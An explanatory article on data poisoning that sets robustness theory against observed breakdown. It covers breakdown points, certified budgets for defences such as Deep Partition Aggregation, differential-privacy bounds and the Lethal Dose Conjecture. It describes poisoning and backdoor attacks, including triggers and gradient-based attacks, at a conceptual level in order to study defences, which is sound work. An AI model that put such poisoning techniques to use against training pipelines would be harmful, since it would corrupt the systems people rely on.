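# Testing theoretical robustness bounds against observed breakdown under data poisoning

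## Data poisoning, robustness bounds and breakdown points

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the examples from which a machine-learning system learns. A spam filter, for instance, learns from training data made up of messages and the labels people have given them, spam or not spam. Training searches for the parameters, the numbers inside the model, that minimize the loss, a measure of error on those examples. Anyone who can add messages to the training data can therefore shift the parameters, and with them the filter's later decisions, without touching the program. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang point out in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) that where a system learns from its users, an attacker can inject data simply by creating an account, with no need to break in.

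Researchers have proposed many defences against data poisoning and proved robustness bounds for some of them. These bounds are theorems that relate the amount of poison to the amount of harm. Some give an amount of poison that a particular defence withstands, and others give an amount that no defence could withstand. Researchers also attack defended systems and record how much poison makes them fail. The proved and observed amounts are hard to compare because they often measure different things.

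### What the attacker may change, and why

A *threat model* specifies what the attacker may change and what the attacker knows. The *poisoning budget* is how much of the data the attacker controls, or how many of the people or machines that supply it.

Steinhardt and colleagues assume the attacker can only add examples. The attacker sees the full clean training set of n examples, knows the defender's algorithm, and adds εn examples. The defender then trains on the mixture. Steinhardt and colleagues chose this restriction because deployed systems constantly collect new reviews, feedback and insurance claims, whereas an attacker would have to compromise the system to alter old records. In *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) let the attacker delete existing examples as well as insert arbitrary ones. Replacing an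 example takes one deletion and one insertion, so an attacker who can make ten replacements is roughly as strong as one who can make twenty of Hammoudeh and Lowd's single operations.

An attacker who can only relabel examples is weaker, because they can change "spam" to "not spam" but cannot rewrite the message. Some attacks, such as those in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023), instead optimise the content of the poisoned examples and leave the labels alone, so that nothing is visibly mislabelled.

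In distributed training, there may be no shared dataset to corrupt. Many machines, called workers, each compute an update to the shared parameters from their own data, and a server combines the updates. A *Byzantine worker* may send any update, including one that no real data would produce. The attacker's budget is then measured in workers.

The attacker is assumed to have a full view of the data and the defence. Steinhardt and colleagues argue that relying on secrecy is poor security practice, and that a determined attacker can often reverse-engineer the details. The assumption is also mathematically convenient, because a guarantee against an attacker who knows everything also covers one who knows less.

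Attackers also have different aims. An indiscriminate attack lowers overall accuracy, which Steinhardt and colleagues liken to a denial-of-service attack. A targeted attack might aim to change a single prediction, such as getting one particular message past a filter, and can succeed while overall accuracy hardly changes. In a backdoor attack, the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger, a pattern chosen by the attacker, and then produces the output the attacker wants. Each aim needs its own *failure criterion*, the stated event that counts as breakdown. This could be a ten-point loss of accuracy for an indiscriminate attack, one changed prediction for a targeted attack, or a given success rate on inputs with the trigger for a backdoor attack. Knowing the budget that causes one of these events is little help in predicting the others.

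### The breakdown point of a mean and a median

Statisticians were studying how much bad data a method can tolerate long before data poisoning attacks on neural networks. Frank Hampel introduced the breakdown point in his 1968 doctoral thesis and published a slightly different definition in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (1971). He had been using a linear approximation of an estimator's response to slight contamination, and he needed some indication of how far the approximation could be trusted. As he recalls in *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (2005), the simplest idea that came to mind was the distance to the nearest point at which the response becomes infinite.

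Hampel's definition concerned the limit of large samples. David Donoho and Peter Huber supplied a version for finite data sets in 1983, and Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, restate it. For an estimator T and a data set X of n values, it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\min\Big\{k : \sup_{X'} |T(X') - T(X)| = \infty\Big\},$$

where X′ ranges over every data set that differs from X in at most k values. In words: find the smallest number of values that an adversary must replace to push the estimate as far away as they like, and divide by n.

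The five numbers 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 have a mean of 4. Adding one more value, 5,980, raises the mean to 1,000. In general, adding a value x to n values with mean m gives a new mean of (nm + x)/(n + 1). This grows without limit as x grows, however large n is, so a single bad value is enough to break the mean. One value's share of the data approaches zero as the sample grows, which is why statisticians usually quote the mean's breakdown point as zero.

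The median of the same five numbers is also 4. If an adversary adds four values of one million each, the median of the nine values is 6, which is still one of the originals. A fifth million moves the median to the midpoint between 6 and 1,000,000, which is 500,003. With n clean values the adversary must add n values, because with any fewer the clean values are in the majority and the median stays within their range. Serfling (2009), in *Inequalities Relating Addition and Replacement Type Finite Sample Breakdown Points*, writes the addition breakdown point as k/(n + k), where k is the number of added values needed, so for the median it is exactly one half. If the adversary replaces values instead, (n + 1)/2 replacements, rounded down, are enough, which is three of the five values here.

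So the addition version gives 50% for these five numbers, and the replacement version gives 60%. Davies and Gather count the smallest number of replacements that breaks the estimator. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, counts the largest number it survives, which gives the same median a breakdown point of 40%. These differences matter little with 60,000 examples. Serfling proves that the addition and replacement versions have the same limit as the sample grows, when those limits exist, and jokingly pardons authors who have compared one estimator's addition figure with another's replacement figure. With only a few values or workers, the choice of convention can determine whether a prediction looks right.

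Davies and Gather show that no translation equivariant estimator can have a breakdown point above one half. An estimator is translation equivariant if shifting every value by some amount shifts the estimate by the same amount, as happens with the mean and median. With six values, an adversary can either move three of them up by a distance λ or leave those three in place and move the other three down by λ. The second corrupted set is the first shifted down by λ, so the two estimates differ by λ, and at least one of them is λ/2 or more away from the estimate on the clean data. Since λ can be as large as the adversary likes, replacing half of the values is always enough to move the estimate arbitrarily far.

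### A high breakdown point is compatible with large errors

The breakdown point is the level of contamination at which the error becomes unbounded. Below it the error is finite but may still be large. For example, adding four values to our five numbers did not break the median, but it did move it from 4 to 6.

Hammoudeh and Lowd use the same five numbers with a stricter failure criterion, a median above 5.4. They show that the median tolerates at most one replacement or two insertions.

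| Event that counts as failure | Fewest added values | Fewest replaced values |
|---|---|---|
| Median exceeds 5.4 | 3 | 2 |
| Median moves without limit | 5 | 3 |

The data and the estimator are the same throughout, and the four answers run from two to five.

Davies and Gather give a more extreme example. They fit the slope of a line through the origin by least squares (choosing the slope that minimises the sum of squared errors), then clip the result to lie between −n and n, where n is the number of data points. For any given data set the clipped slope is bounded, so its breakdown point is 1, the highest possible value. Yet with a thousand data points, one bad value can move the estimate to 1,000. The limit of one half applies to equivariant estimators, and clipping removes equivariance. Hampel objects in his discussion that the example plays with asymptotics, and few people would take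 the breakdown point of 1 as a reason to use this estimator. Loh's description of the breakdown point as "a very rough notion" seems fair.

Hampel offers a rule of thumb for contamination below the breakdown point. Under mild conditions, he reports, the straight-line approximation seems to be very accurate up to about a quarter of the breakdown point and remains usable somewhat beyond half of it. In this account, the harm starts with the first bad value and grows steadily, and the breakdown point marks only where it can become unbounded. A classifier's accuracy cannot fall below zero, so the harm is always bounded and somebody has to decide how much lost accuracy counts as failure.

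### Three thresholds from theory and one from experiment

For a fixed system, threat model and failure criterion, the *true breakdown budget* is the smallest budget at which a permitted attack succeeds. We can find it by hand for the median of five numbers, but nobody knows it for most trained models. Theorists study it, or a closely related quantity, using three kinds of number.

A *certified budget* is the largest budget at which a proof rules out failure under the stated threat model. For Hammoudeh and Lowd's median, it is two insertions. Their certificates for real models treat the predictions of many submodels or neighbouring examples somewhat like votes. These certificates cover up to 50% of test predictions when the attacker corrupts 1% of the training set, and up to 30% when the attacker corrupts 4%. The remaining predictions may or may not be fragile, because the proof does not cover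 them.

An *impossibility threshold* is the smallest budget at which no algorithm can guarantee success on every problem in a stated class. The limit of one half for translation-equivariant estimators is an example, and there are similar limits on the number of Byzantine workers. The threshold depends on the stated class. Davies and Gather note that if we know in advance what range the answer must lie in, we can build an estimator with a breakdown point of 1, so the limit of one half no longer applies.

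A *reachability threshold* is the budget below which no poisoned data can make training settle on a chosen set of model parameters. Lu and colleagues derive such thresholds. Training settles where the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to the parameters, is zero. At the attacker's chosen parameters, the clean data usually give a nonzero gradient, which the poisoned data must cancel exactly. In logistic regression, a standard method for sorting examples into two classes, each poisoned example can contribute only a limited amount in the required direction. If the threshold for some set of parameters were half the size of the clean data, an attacker would need at least 500 poisoned examples against 1,000 clean ones to reach those parameters, however extreme the poisoned examples were.

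Least-squares regression has no such protection when the poisoned values are unrestricted. Lu and colleagues show that an arbitrarily small share of poison can then produce any target parameters, and they connect this result to a breakdown point of zero. The mean has the same weakness, since it is the single number that minimises squared error. However, a reachability threshold applies only to one chosen set of parameters. An attacker who only wants to do damage may find another set that is nearly as harmful and takes less poison to reach.

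The *empirical breakdown point* is the smallest budget at which an attack that someone has run met the failure criterion. Steinhardt and colleagues attacked a classifier of IMDB film reviews, protected by an outlier filter, and raised its test error from 12% to 23% by adding poison equal to 3% of the clean data. If failure means a test error of 20%, the empirical breakdown point is at most 3%, since a smaller dose might have been enough. That run found no breakdown if failure means a test error of 30%. On two image data sets with the same kind of filter, their attacks never pushed the error above 4%, even with poison equal to 30% of the clean data, so the 20% criterion gives no empirical breakdown point in the range they tried.

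### Percentages of clean data and of mixed data

"3% poison" can mean two things. Steinhardt and colleagues, like Lu and colleagues, divide the number of poisoned examples by the number of clean ones. Many theorems use the share of the whole training set after the poison has gone in. If the attacker adds en examples to n clean ones, the mixture contains n + en examples, and the poisoned share is

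$$\frac{en}{n + en} = \frac{e}{1+e}.$$

| Poison as a share of the clean data | Poison as a share of the mixed data |
|---|---|
| 3% | 2.9% |
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 30% | 23.1% |
| 100% | 50% |

At 3%, the difference between measuring poison relative to the clean data and relative to the total is too small to matter. At 100%, it is a factor of two. A budget of 100% of the clean data means equal amounts of poisoned and clean data, not that no clean data remains. Lu and colleagues run attacks at this level. The median's breakdown point of one half is the same budget measured as a share of the total.

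Dividing the poisoned share of the mixed data by one minus that share gives the amount of poison as a fraction of the clean data. If a theorem covers poison up to 20% of the mixed data and an experimenter has 1,000 clean examples, the theorem covers up to 250 added examples, because 250 out of 1,250 is 20%. An experimenter who reads the 20% as a share of the clean data will stop at 200, short of the theorem's limit.

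Replacing examples needs no such conversion because the data set stays the same size. But an experimenter might use "10% poison" to describe either replacing 100 of 1,000 examples, which leaves 900 clean ones, or adding 100, which leaves all 1,000. When the budget is a fraction of workers, one Byzantine worker among twenty counts as 5%, even if that worker holds half of the data.

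## What an experiment can show about a robustness bound

Suppose a proof guarantees that a spam filter's verdict on one message will not change if an attacker adds up to 12 examples to the training data. An experimenter then manages to change the verdict by adding 40 examples, and no smaller attack has worked. If both results concern the same filter, training data and threat model, the certified budget is 12, the empirical breakdown point is 40, and the true breakdown budget could be anything from 13 to 40. In general,

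$$\text{certified budget} < \text{true breakdown budget} \le \text{empirical breakdown point}.$$

The first inequality is strict because the system withstands the certified budget but breaks at the true breakdown budget. The true and observed breakdown budgets can be equal, since the experimenter may have found the best possible attack. A better proof raises the lower end of the range, and a better attack lowers the upper end.

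An attack that succeeds with 9 examples violates this ordering. If the attack stayed within the threat model, the proof, one of its assumptions or the code that computes the certificate must be wrong.

The undecided range between the lower and upper bounds is often wide. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) study how many labels an attacker who can change only labels must change to make a linear classifier, which separates two classes with a flat boundary, give a particular test point the class the attacker wants. For a data set of 1,335 letters, all Ds or Os, their lower bound averages 0.68 labels and their upper bound 38.16. For 80,136 census records, the averages are 87.19 and 2,542.06. They also prove that finding the exact number is NP-complete, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist.

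Gupta and colleagues' upper bound can differ from the empirical breakdown point because they count an attack as successful if *some* linear classifier fits every poisoned label and gives the test point the desired class, but training may produce a different classifier. When they changed the labels and trained on the census data, the test point got the desired class only about 33% of the time. The lower bound also covers only classifiers that fit all the poisoned labels, so a trained model that makes some mistakes on its own training data could fail with fewer changed labels than the bound.

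We can also fix the budget and bound the damage. Steinhardt and colleagues did this for an idealised outlier filter that knows the true centre of each class. With poison equal to 30% of the clean data, they certified a test error of at most 7% on handwritten 1s and 7s and at most 10% on photographs of dogs and fish. Their attacks never pushed the error above 4% on either data set. The 30% budget is therefore certified on both if failure means an error above 10%. With a 5% threshold, we can't tell whether the filter fails, because the bounds are above 5% and the attacks stayed below it. The certificates also rely on the approximations that training and test loss are close and that the filter removes little useful clean data, so an attack that exceeded a bound might only show that one of these approximations was poor.

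### Which attacks, problems and parameters a theorem covers

Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, define a certificate for a training set and a test input taken together. Call this pair w, let B(w) be the set of all permitted corruptions of it, and let g be the procedure that trains a model and makes the prediction. The prediction is robust if

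$$g(w') = g(w) \quad \text{for every } w' \in B(w).$$

"Every" here means every attack, with the training set, test input and defence held fixed. A certificate for one message therefore doesn't cover the next message, or the same message under a different defence. For example, when Steinhardt and colleagues replaced their idealised filter with one that estimates the class centres from the poisoned data, the error on handwritten digits reached 40% at the 30% budget. This does not contradict the 7% bound, which was for the idealised filter.

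To test a certificate, an attack must also fall within the permitted set, B(w). Rose and Oprea limit how many training examples the attacker may replace, how far each may move, how much the labels may change and how far the test input may move. An attack that replaces few enough examples but moves them too far is outside B(w), so its success would not refute the certificate. Surviving an attack of the wrong kind is not evidence for the proof either. *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024) offers guarantees only against targeted attacks but also includes tests against backdoors. Those results are useful to someone choosing a defence, but they do not test the guarantee.

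A model may be robust even if its certified budget is low. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) describes its certificate as "sound (but potentially incomplete)", meaning that any guarantee it gives holds, but it may fail to certify a robust model.

An impossibility threshold marks the point at which every algorithm fails on at least one problem in the class, though different algorithms may fail on different problems. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) prove a threshold of 1/(2 + B²) for the fraction of Byzantine workers in distributed training. B limits how quickly the differences between honest workers' gradients can grow as their average gradient grows. With B = 1, the threshold is one third.

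The proof uses two scenarios in which the server receives the same inputs. One group of workers has data whose best parameter value is z, and a second group of the same size has data whose best value is 0. The remaining workers' data also favors 0, but only slightly. The first group is Byzantine in one scenario, and the second group is Byzantine in the other. The server has to give the same answer in both scenarios, and any answer has a large error in at least one of them.

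An algorithm that ignores the data and always answers 0 is exactly right when the group at z is Byzantine. An experimenter who ran only that scenario would see perfect performance above the impossibility threshold, and the theorem would still be true. Ordinary data sets resemble the construction even less, so there is no reason to expect each of them to cause failure as soon as the budget passes the threshold. Failure well below the threshold is also consistent with the theorem, since a server that simply averages the updates can fail with a single Byzantine worker.

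A reachability threshold covers only one set of target parameters, so poisoning below it can still do serious damage. In Lu and colleagues' results for logistic regression on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the target parameters would lower accuracy by 70.87 percentage points. They report a threshold of 1.15 times the clean data, using a formula for two classes, but the threshold they prove for ten classes is about four times smaller, roughly 0.29. Poison equal to 0.10 of the clean data is below both thresholds and cannot produce the target parameters. It still lowered accuracy by 63.83 points, because training settled on other parameters that were nearly as bad.

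A guarantee about accuracy would require finding the lowest threshold among all parameters that do enough damage. Lu and colleagues describe this extension and credit a reviewer with warning that it may be infeasible to compute if the set of parameters is too ambitious.

### Verdicts for each kind of threshold

The table applies when the experiment matches the theorem's threat model and assumptions. Reachability has two rows because the verdict depends on whether failure means reaching the target parameters or losing accuracy.

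| Threshold | Failure below it | Failure just above it | Survival above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified budget (deterministic) | Contradiction: look for an error in the proof, code or experiment | The certificate is close to the true breakdown budget | The certificate may be loose, or the attack weak |
| Impossibility threshold | No contradiction: this algorithm may be worse than the best one | Compatible with the theorem, but weak support for it | No contradiction: this may not be one of the hard problems |
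| Reachability threshold, failure means reaching the target | Contradiction | The threshold is nearly exact for this target | The attack may have missed the right poison, or none may exist |
| Reachability threshold, failure means losing accuracy | No contradiction: other parameters may also do damage | No confirmation unless training reached the target | Does not show that the threshold is wrong |

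For a certified budget, "below" includes the threshold itself, because the proof covers it. If the certificate covers 12 added examples and an attack succeeds with 13, the true breakdown budget is exactly 13.

An experiment could contradict an impossibility theorem only if it used the problems constructed in the proof, so a good result on a standard data set would not contradict it. If one algorithm stayed below the proven minimum error in both of Allouah and colleagues' scenarios, there would be a mistake in the proof or the experiment.

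For reachability, the last column depends on the model. Lu and colleagues prove that for linear models with two classes and unrestricted poison, crossing the threshold is generally both necessary and sufficient for reaching the target. If an attack above the threshold misses its target in that setting, suitable poison generally exists and the attack did not find it. For neural networks, they prove only that the attacker must reach the threshold, so an attack above it may fail because no suitable poison exists.

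### Guarantees that allow some failures

A deterministic certificate has no exceptions, so one valid counterexample refutes it. Rose and Oprea's certificates are probabilistic. Their defence trains many models on random subsamples of the data, usually with added random noise, and averages the predictions. The certificate depends on the average over all possible subsamples and noise, which they estimate from 10,000 trained models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. They allow a 0.001 probability that the estimate is wrong.

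Suppose an experimenter has 10,000 certificates, each with at most a 0.001 chance of being wrong. On average, up to ten could be wrong, so one broken certificate doesn't refute the bound. Fifty would be overwhelming evidence of a mistake if the errors were independent. But they may not be independent: if the same models vote on every test image, one unlucky batch of models can make many certificates wrong at once. Without independence, the bound implies only that the chance of fifty or more errors is at most 10/50, or 20%.

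The guarantee applies to the average over all possible models, but an experimenter sees a vote among finitely many. If the vote is close, retraining with new random choices could change the prediction even without poison.

A guarantee about overall accuracy can hold even when individual predictions fail. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gives an example with two test images, in which the attacker can poison enough data to change either prediction but not both. The certified fraction, the share of images whose predictions are individually guaranteed to be correct, is therefore 0%. The certified accuracy is 50%, because at least one prediction always stays correct. An attack that changes one prediction is consistent with the 50% guarantee.

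An experimenter could attack the first image in one run and the second in another, and succeed both times. The 100% success rate would not contradict the 50% certified accuracy, because each run used a different poisoned training set. The success rates in *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising*, for example, are averages over 100 runs with different targets, so they measure how often a targeted attack works, not the accuracy of any one poisoned model.

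Some guarantees bound the expected accuracy over the randomness in training. Rose and Oprea trace one line of such work to differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any single example can affect the result of training. One bad training run does not refute such a bound, so the experimenter has to repeat the training on the same poisoned data and compare the average accuracy with the bound, allowing for sampling error.

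### How much weight to give survival

Herley (2016) points out in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that observation can show a system to be insecure but can never show it to be secure. He reports using a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. The password might have been safe, or nobody might have tried hard enough to guess it. Steinhardt and colleagues likewise point out that the space of poisoning attacks is so large that a defence's success against known attacks cannot rule out failure against a new one.

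We can still learn from attacks despite Herley's asymmetry. A single counterexample can refute the claim that a defence is *sufficient*, so that claim is worth testing. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) recommends developing security claims through counterexamples, following the philosopher Imre Lakatos's idea that even mathematical theorems develop this way.

Surviving an attack never proves that a defence has no weakness, but it can make a weakness less likely. Suppose we start with even odds that some permitted attack would break a defence. The defence then survives an attack that would find such a weakness nine times out of ten if it existed. The probability of a weakness falls from 50% to about 9%. If the attack would have found it only one time in ten, the probability falls only to about 47%. Surviving ten such weak attacks would bring it down to about 26% if their chances of success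 were independent, but ten variants of one idea tend to fail together, so surviving them would lower the probability less.

So the weight of the evidence depends on how capable the attacks are, and the experimenter has to demonstrate that capability separately. In Lu and colleagues' experiments on MNIST logistic regression, two earlier attacks, TGDA and Gradient Matching, reduced accuracy by only 8.97 and 12.13 points, even with as much poison as clean data. Their own attack, Gradient Canceling, reduced it by 26.77 points with a tenth as much poison, even when they restricted the poisoned images to the range of the clean data. If failure means a loss of 20 points, anyone who had run only the earlier attacks would have overestimated the breakdown budget by at least a factor of ten.

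### Close numbers without a prediction

A near match between a calculated number and an observed one can confirm a theory only if the theory predicted that number. Lu and colleagues also attacked models protected by Deep Partition Aggregation, a defence that trains separate models on separate parts of the data and takes a vote. In one experiment, the attack lowered an undefended model's accuracy by 8.25 percentage points, and the defence recovered 4.04 of them. The defence had certified 49.23% of the test images, and 49.23% of 8.25 is 4.06. This near match doesn't confirm the theory, because the share of images certified doesn't predict the share of lost accuracy that the defence will recover.

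The share of lost accuracy recovered closely matches the share of images certified, but no theorem implies that the two should be equal. The certificate guarantees that accuracy under a permitted attack stays above 49.23%, and observed accuracy stayed above 85%. The match is also worse in other experiments. On a convolutional neural network, a kind often used for images, the defence certified 47.22% of the images and recovered about 40% of the lost accuracy.

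The choice of failure criterion can also create a match, so someone who picks the criterion after seeing the results can produce either a match or a mismatch. With unrestricted Gradient Canceling on MNIST logistic regression, the loss was 63.83 points when the poison equalled 10% of the clean data and 67.01 points when it equalled 100%. If failure means losing 65 points, the smallest tested budget that causes it is 100%, which looks close to the reported reachability threshold of 115%. If failure means losing 60 points, that budget is 10% or less.

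A better test is to change something that should move the threshold and see whether the breakdown moves with it. Allouah and colleagues' formula gives a threshold of one half for B = 0, one third for B = 1 and one sixth for B = 2. An algorithm that breaks whenever a third of the workers are Byzantine, whatever the value of B, would match the formula at B = 1, but it would break below the predicted threshold at B = 0 and above it at B = 2. Neither mismatch would contradict the impossibility theorem, but together they would show that the match at B = 1 was a coincidence.

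## Computing the threshold a theory predicts

Theorems about poisoning usually state their bounds as formulas, but an experimenter needs the bound as a count of training examples. Converting the formula to a count takes four steps.

1. Write down the claim with its threat model and failure criterion. "Robust to 12" might mean 12 insertions, 12 replacements or 12 changed labels, and it might concern one prediction or the accuracy on a whole test set.
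2. Convert the budget into the experiment's units.
3. Put in the quantities that the formula leaves open. Some come from the design of the defence, such as the number of models that vote. Others need measuring, such as the vote counts, the failure rate without poison, or B in Allouah and colleagues' threshold for Byzantine workers.
4. Carry the uncertainty in the measurements through to the answer. For a certified budget this means taking the pessimistic end of each confidence interval, because a lucky measurement would otherwise produce a budget that the proof doesn't support.

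### Deep Partition Aggregation

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into k parts, trains one model on each part, and returns the class with the most votes. A hash function, a fixed rule for turning an example into a number, assigns each example to a part. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by k and use the remainder. Each assignment depends only on the example itself, so inserting one example can't move any other example to a different part.

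An inserted or deleted example therefore changes one part, at most one model, and at most one vote. The worst change takes a vote from the leading class and gives it to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the leading class c has $n_c$ votes, the prediction is safe against

$$\bar\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\left(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\right)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

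insertions and deletions in any combination. The term $\mathbb{1}[c' < c]$ deals with ties. Levine and Feizi number the classes and give a tie to the lower number, so a lower-numbered rival needs one vote fewer to win, and the formula credits it with one extra vote.

Suppose 50 models vote on an image, with 34 for class A, 10 for class B and 6 for other classes. Ties between A and B go to A. The formula gives (34 − 10)/2 = 12. If 12 votes move from A to B, the count is 22 to 22 and A still wins. If a thirteenth moves, B wins 23 to 21. If ties went to B, the formula would give 11.5, which rounds down to 11.

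CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a budget of 12 is 0.024% of the clean data. Twelve is also 24% of the 50 models, and a unanimous vote for A would survive changes to 25 of them. Majority voting therefore looks much more robust when we count models than when we count images. The percentages differ by a factor of 1,000 because each model trains on about 1,000 images, and the proof allows for a single bad image flipping a model's vote.

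A real model's vote may be much harder to flip. If each vote took ten inserted images to flip, the attacker would need 130 images to flip 13 votes, and the true breakdown budget would be more than ten times the certified budget. The certificate can't account for this because it uses only the vote counts.

A replacement uses two units of this budget, as it does for Hammoudeh and Lowd. The new image usually has a different pixel sum and may join a different part, so two models can change. A certificate of 12 therefore covers only six replacements, and changing the prediction by replacing 12 images would not refute it. Levine and Feizi also count a label change as two units. With their pixel-sum rule, however, a relabelled image stays in the same part and affects only one model, so the argument behind the certificate covers 12 relabelled images.

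The argument also requires that the models share nothing that depends on the whole training set. Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each part and fix the random seed, so that each model depends only on its own part. They also corrected the borrowed network code, which had rescaled the pixels using constants computed from the full training set. They call this a minor error, but it would have invalidated the certificate, since one inserted image could have shifted the constants for all k models.

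The table gives the budget at which Levine and Feizi certify half of the test images. A test image counts only if the defence also classifies it correctly.

| Training data | Models | Certified insertions and deletions | Share of clean data | Accuracy without poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60,000 images | 1,200 | 448 | 0.75% | 95.85% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 509 | 0.85% | 93.36% |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 50 | 9 | 0.018% | 70.16% |
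| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 0.010% | 55.65% |
| German traffic signs, 39,209 images | 50 | 20 | 0.051% | 89.20% |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 4 | 0.010% | 55.90% |

The certified budget can't exceed k/2, where k is the number of models, so training more models raises that limit. But each model then has less data and is less accurate. On MNIST, using more models is worth the lost accuracy if we care mostly about the budget. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 models to 250 lowers the budget from 9 to 5, and with 1,000 models the defence classifies fewer than half of the images correctly even without poison. The same training data can therefore give quite different predicted thresholds, depending on how many models the defender trains.

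Levine and Feizi also have a version for attackers who can only change labels. Each model can then train on all the images, using only the labels from its own part. On CIFAR-10 with 50 models, the budget for half of the test images is 25 changed labels. This is the largest budget possible with 50 models, so the votes must have been nearly unanimous, and the figure reflects the number of models more than how hard the predictions are to change. The budget rises to 124 with 250 models and 392 with 1,000, while accuracy without poisoning falls only from 90.89% to 89.02%.

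### The bound from differential privacy

Differential privacy limits the effect of each record by adding noise during training. A training procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible models,

$$P(M(D') \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D) \in S).$$

The probabilities in the definition of differential privacy come from the noise drawn during training. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) uses this definition to derive a bound on poisoning. The attacker in the paper knows the data and the training procedure but not the particular noise that will be drawn.

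An attacker who changes k records can get from the clean data to the poisoned data in k steps of one record each. Every step multiplies the probability by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so all k steps together multiply it by at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$. Now let S be the set of models that meet the failure criterion, for example all the spam filters that let a particular message through. To raise the probability of failure from p to q, the attacker needs

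$$k \ge \left\lceil \frac{1}{\varepsilon} \ln\frac{q}{p} \right\rceil$$

changed records. Ma and colleagues prove the bound for the expected value of any cost that is never negative or never positive, and the probability of failure is a special case.

Raising a 1% failure rate to 50% means multiplying it by 50. The natural logarithm of 50 is 3.91, and dividing that by ε = 0.1 gives 39.1, so the attacker needs at least 40 records. With 39 records the failure rate can reach at most 49.4%. If breakdown means failing in at least half of all training runs, the certified budget is 39 records, regardless of the size of the training set.

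The experimenter has to estimate the 1% failure rate by training repeatedly on the clean data. If 10 of 1,000 runs fail, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. The predicted threshold is 34 records at the upper end of that interval and 47 at the lower end. The defensible prediction is therefore that the attacker needs at least 34 records, even though the point estimate gives 40.

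The answer is even more sensitive to ε. With ε = 1, the attacker might need only four records. Many procedures satisfy only a weaker condition, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, which adds a small constant δ to the right-hand side of the definition. Ma and colleagues derive a separate formula for this condition, which gives 33 records instead of 40 when δ = 0.001. Under the weaker condition, enough poisoned records could also make failure certain, which pure ε-differential privacy rules out.

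The definition of a step also needs checking. Ma and colleagues count any change to a record as one step. Other definitions of differential privacy count only adding or removing a record, so a replacement takes two steps and the 40 records become 20 replacements.

Ma and colleagues attacked differentially private models by changing up to 100 records, and found a gap between their results and the bound in all of these experiments. They suggest that the attacks may have been too weak, or that the bound may be loose because it does not account for how the particular model learns. With ε = 0.1 and 100 changed records, the bound allows probabilities to grow by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so it rules out very little. One of the data sets had only 310 records, so 100 records made up nearly a third of it.

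### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

The certificates so far each apply to one kind of defence. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, ask how much poison would defeat every defence on a given task. They conjecture that if the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to get a test input right, no defence with N training examples can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned ones.

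More formally, n is the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner predicts the right class with at least a fixed probability. The attacker knows the distribution of the clean data and can insert and delete examples. Under the conjecture, the attacker can reduce any learner's chance of a correct prediction to that of a random guess with an average of at most Θ(N/n) insertions and deletions, where Θ means "up to a constant factor".

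Intuitively, if about N/n of the N examples are poisoned, a random sample of n examples will contain about one poisoned example. A learner that needs n examples to learn the task is therefore not guaranteed a clean sample of that size.

The conjecture applies only to learners that use their data. For two of their tasks, Wang and colleagues require that swapping the relevant "cat" and "dog" labels in the training set also swaps the learner's probabilities of answering "cat" and "dog". This excludes a learner that always answers "cat" and happens to be right, which is similar to the algorithm that always answers 0 in Allouah and colleagues' scenario.

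The supporting argument also resembles Allouah and colleagues' proof, in that it relies on two situations the learner can't tell apart. Consider two data distributions that call for different answers on the same test input. Let d be the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Wang and colleagues prove two things:

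- Telling the distributions apart with a fixed level of confidence takes a number of examples at least proportional to 1/d.
- An attacker can make N examples from one distribution look exactly like N examples from the other by changing dN of them on average.

If d = 0.01, for instance, a test needs at least 50 examples to answer "first distribution" 50 percentage points more often when the first distribution is the true one than when the second is. With 50,000 training examples, an attacker needs to change about 500 to make the two distributions indistinguishable.

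Wang and colleagues prove the predicted scaling for three idealised problems. In the first, the examples already fall into k perfect clusters and the learner only has to match clusters to labels. The learner needs a number of clean examples at least proportional to k, and poisoning a share of the data proportional to 1/k defeats any learner. In the second, the learner has to memorise m unrelated inputs, and m takes the place of k. In the third, the classes form overlapping Gaussian clouds. None of these problems is close to image recognition with a neural network, for which their paper does not prove the conjecture.

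An experimenter can't compute a threshold from the conjecture because the constant is unknown. With N = 50,000 and n = 1,000, N/n is 50. If the constant were 0.1, the limit would be 5 examples, and if it were 10, the limit would be 500. The conjecture still predicts that a task that takes half as many examples to learn should tolerate about twice as much poison.

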